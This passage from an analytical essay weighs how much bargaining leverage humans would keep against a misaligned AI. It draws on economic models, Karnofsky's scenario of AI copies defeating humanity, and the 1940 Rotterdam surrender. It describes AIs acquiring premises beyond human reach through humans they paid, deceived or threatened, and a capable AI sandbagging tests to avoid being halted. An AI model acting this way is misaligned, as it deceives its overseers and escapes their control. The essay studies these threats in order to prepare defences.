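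Tens of millions of people make up less than 1 per cent of the world's population. If 99 per cent of eight billion people refused to help an AI, 80 million would still be willing. The AI could carry on if enough of them had the right skills and lived in the right places. Lee stresses that they might not, since a mine in Chile needs workers in Chile. A strike by a few thousand chip engineers could therefore hinder the AI more than a boycott by a billion other people, which fits Sharp's point that losing specialists weakens a ruler disproportionately.

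The number of people an AI needs will presumably fall. If it started at 20 million and halved every year, it would be about 20,000 after ten years. Cotra warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might get by with a few who had been coerced or had willingly changed sides.

### Mohseni's model of leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines the hope that people and AI will keep treating each other well because each needs the other. In its model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People with a share *x* get a benefit of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are when people use them. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1. AI raises *s*, so people can be as well off as before with a smaller share, *x*ₕ = 1/*s*. For example, if AI makes resources five times as productive, people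 need only 20 per cent of them.

Two other numbers describe human leverage. The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help, so 1 − *θ* measures its dependence. The cost of conflict, *γ*, is how much people could make the AI lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help. Mohseni proves that an AI that does not care about people will prefer a deal that leaves them better off than before AI to no deal only if

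*x*ₕ < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

Suppose again that people need 20 per cent. An AI that would lose 30 per cent of its productivity without them could accept such a deal even if they could do it no other harm. If it would lose only 5 per cent, people would also need to be able to destroy more than 15 per cent of its output. They might be able to destroy 20 per cent today. But if the AI's productive power grew tenfold and their ability to do damage did not, that 20 per cent would shrink to 2. The two kinds of leverage would then total 7 per cent, well short of the 20 per cent people need.

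Meeting the condition does not guarantee people a good deal. The share must also be large enough to sustain human workers and institutions, or the AI loses their help. An AI with much greater bargaining power could hold out until people accepted little more than they would get without a deal, or little more than they needed to keep working.

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that a more capable AI will depend less on people and lose proportionately less in a conflict. The first assumption could be wrong if new tasks for people keep appearing. Mohseni also compares every deal with life before AI, whereas survivors of an attack would probably settle for much less. In the last example, they could still ask for up to 7 per cent of the resources, if that were enough to keep them working. If the condition fails, people will be worse off than before AI, but they may still have something to bargain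 with.

Another of the paper's results is especially relevant to survivors without a common leadership. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group will get no more than it would if bargaining failed. Suppose three groups each control a power station and the AI needs only one. Together they could demand a large part of what the electricity is worth to the AI, but if they acted separately, they would undercut one another until the price was close to nothing. The AI would not need to threaten anyone to deal with people one by one.

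Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. Cotra similarly wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs over time. Such a count might be hard to fake. Mohseni shows that if people plan to halt any AI that becomes too capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, but it would presumably find it harder to hide how many technicians a chip factory employs.

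### When a powerful AI might hold back

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives more reason for hope. It analyzes when an AI that wants what people produce, but gives no weight to their welfare, would stop short of taking everything. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by doing so than by putting up with it, the AI will trade instead. If it is too strong to punish but people can flee to a rival AI's territory, it will take less so that they stay. An AI with no rivals will tax people rather than plunder them if it is patient enough, because people who have lost everything produce little. Even an AI with only one chance to take something may have to pay in advance if people refuse to produce more than they need to live on. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people cannot punish or escape and that cares little about the future.

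Suppose that plunder brings an AI 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, while taxation brings 40 every year. Taxation is better for the AI if it values next year's output more than two-thirds as much as this year's. But if the AI could use what it had seized to produce 45 units in every later year without any people, plunder would be better however patient the AI was. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that plunder brings less than taxation in later years.

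Thompson defends this assumption by arguing that even an AI that is better at everything would benefit from leaving routine work to people and using its computing power for tasks that only it can do. Mohseni replies that this holds only if people's work is worth more to the AI than the resources they need. Horses and mules in the United States did not meet a similar condition, and most of them disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

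An AI that taxed people would still be an autocrat, and Thompson grants that the same reasoning would apply to an AI that enslaved them. But some of the leverage in Thompson's model would suit a leaderless population well, because no one has to organise it. A family can flee to a milder ruler, and a farmer who expects to lose any surplus has a reason not to grow one. Punishing a powerful AI, however, would take many groups acting together.

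### Whether AIs could defeat humanity by numbers

Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat all of humanity without being much cleverer than people, if they had that aim and worked together. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could then earn money to pay for more. The estimate assumes that training a system takes vastly more computing power than running it, and there would be fewer copies if each did a lot of computing on each task. But even a tenth as many would far outnumber any army.

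Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate. This assumption matters a great deal, because AIs with conflicting aims might compete for human help, as the rivals in Thompson's model do. The agents that shared accounts in the UK AI Security Institute's tests all had the same task, so their behavior is weak evidence of what AIs with different tasks and owners would do.

People might try to switch off the AIs' computers, but Karnofsky argues that AIs could first acquire premises and equipment out of people's reach, with help from humans they had paid, deceived or threatened. Sharp's theory applies better here than anywhere else in the argument, since every human ally might refuse, defect or tell the police. But some allies would not know who they were working for, and an AI that needed only a few could keep looking until it found them.

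The AIs would then have to turn a secure base into enough physical force to overpower everyone else. Lee's points about repairs and unwritten knowledge are most persuasive at this stage, because even AIs that could do the work of hundreds of millions of engineers cannot replace a worn motor without bodies. But AIs that had many people working for them would not need robots for every job. These difficulties are better reasons to expect a delay than to think that AIs could never win. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about how long the delay might be.

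### Rotterdam and the Dutch surrender

An attacker may not have to overpower everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, raised this objection to RAND's study of extinction. It pointed out that the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and that nine million people then surrendered because they thought further resistance was pointless.

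Rotterdam's official list of 1,150 names covers all five days of fighting in the city, not just the great bombardment of 14 May, and includes 210 Dutch and 125 German soldiers, according to DutchNews.nl's *First official list of victims of Rotterdam bombing published after 82 years* (2022). On 14 May, 711 people died. Older accounts, such as Anne Frank House's *Germany bombs Rotterdam. The Netherlands surrenders*, give about 850.

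The Dutch army was already losing before the bombing, which makes the surrender less remarkable than the lower toll suggests. By the evening of 13 May, German tanks had cut the western Netherlands off from the Allied armies, and Dutch troops were abandoning their main eastern defence line. The cabinet had authorised the commander-in-chief, General Henri Winkelman, to surrender when he saw fit, then left for England. The bombing brought forward a defeat that was probably days away.

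Winkelman at first meant to fight on even after the bombing, as Brolsma and Kuitenbrouwer recount in *The Shadow of Rotterdam* (2025). He changed his mind when he learned that the Germans had threatened Utrecht as well, and that evening he announced on the radio that the armed forces would surrender. So one man with recognised authority made the decision without consulting the country's nine million people. The surrender did not cover everyone, and fighting went on for several days in the province of Zeeland while the government continued the war from London.

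The Germans then needed Dutch cooperation to run the country, and mostly got it. Officials generally stayed at their posts, and Dutch police and railway staff helped the Germans deport more than 100,000 Jews, nearly all of whom the Germans murdered. But many people resisted. Workers in and around Amsterdam went on strike in February 1941 against the persecution of the Jews, and much larger strikes followed in 1943. Small, scattered groups produced an illegal press, and the digital collection that Brolsma and Kuitenbrouwer used contains 955 of its titles. Hundreds of the people in these groups died in camps or were executed.

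In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile in London called a railway strike, which lasted until the liberation. The Germans brought in their own staff to run military trains and blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. The strike also stopped trains that carried food, which worsened a famine that killed about 20,000 people that winter. The Germans needed the railway workers but could partly replace them, while people in the cities could not replace the food. An AI with its own workers and power supply could be in a much stronger position than the Germans were.

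A population without leaders could not have surrendered in one evening. The threat to Utrecht worked because Winkelman could give the Germans what they wanted. If nobody could have ordered the army to stop, some units would probably have fought on, and the Germans would have had less to gain from threats. But they could have bombed Utrecht anyway, and no one could have offered them anything to prevent it. They could also have forced towns to surrender separately. The commander in Rotterdam had surrendered the city that afternoon, before Winkelman's announcement.

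Without leaders, people would therefore probably take longer to subdue but be less able to negotiate terms. A delay would have mattered to the Germans in May 1940, because they wanted their troops for the campaign in Belgium and France. It would matter much less to an AI that had plenty of time and no use for the people it was fighting.

### Dependence, speed and enforcement

Leverage depends first on what the AI still needs and who controls those things. If it needs thousands of skilled workers at a few sites, those workers could have a lot of power, but only if they act together and the AI cannot force them to work. If it can run and repair everything itself, a strike will achieve nothing, and survivors will have to rely on the damage they can do. An AI that expects survivors to use their leverage has a reason to attack them first.

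Speed matters because a strike takes effect only as the opponent's stocks run out. If an AI has spare parts for six months and the strikers have food for three, it can wait, and it could use the time to build replacements for them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that very rapid AI progress would leave no time for long deliberation, and that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them in advance. Groups of survivors would therefore be better placed if they already knew which work they would stop and who may decide to restart it.

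Any bargain would also need enforcement on both sides. Survivors would have to stop their own militants from attacking the AI after a truce, much as Iran's government needed to control its armed factions. The AI would have to be unable to break the agreement once it had grown stronger. Thompson suggests that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax, because people would produce more if they trusted it not to rise. But Mohseni points out that the AI may later be able to outwit whoever enforces such a commitment, so people should set it up while they can still halt the AI's development.

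The survivors' most dependable guarantee of a truce might be to keep control of something the AI needed, so that they could withhold it again. The truce would then last only as long as the AI had that need. If its terms let the AI build its own power stations and repair its own machines, the survivors would be giving up their means of enforcing it.
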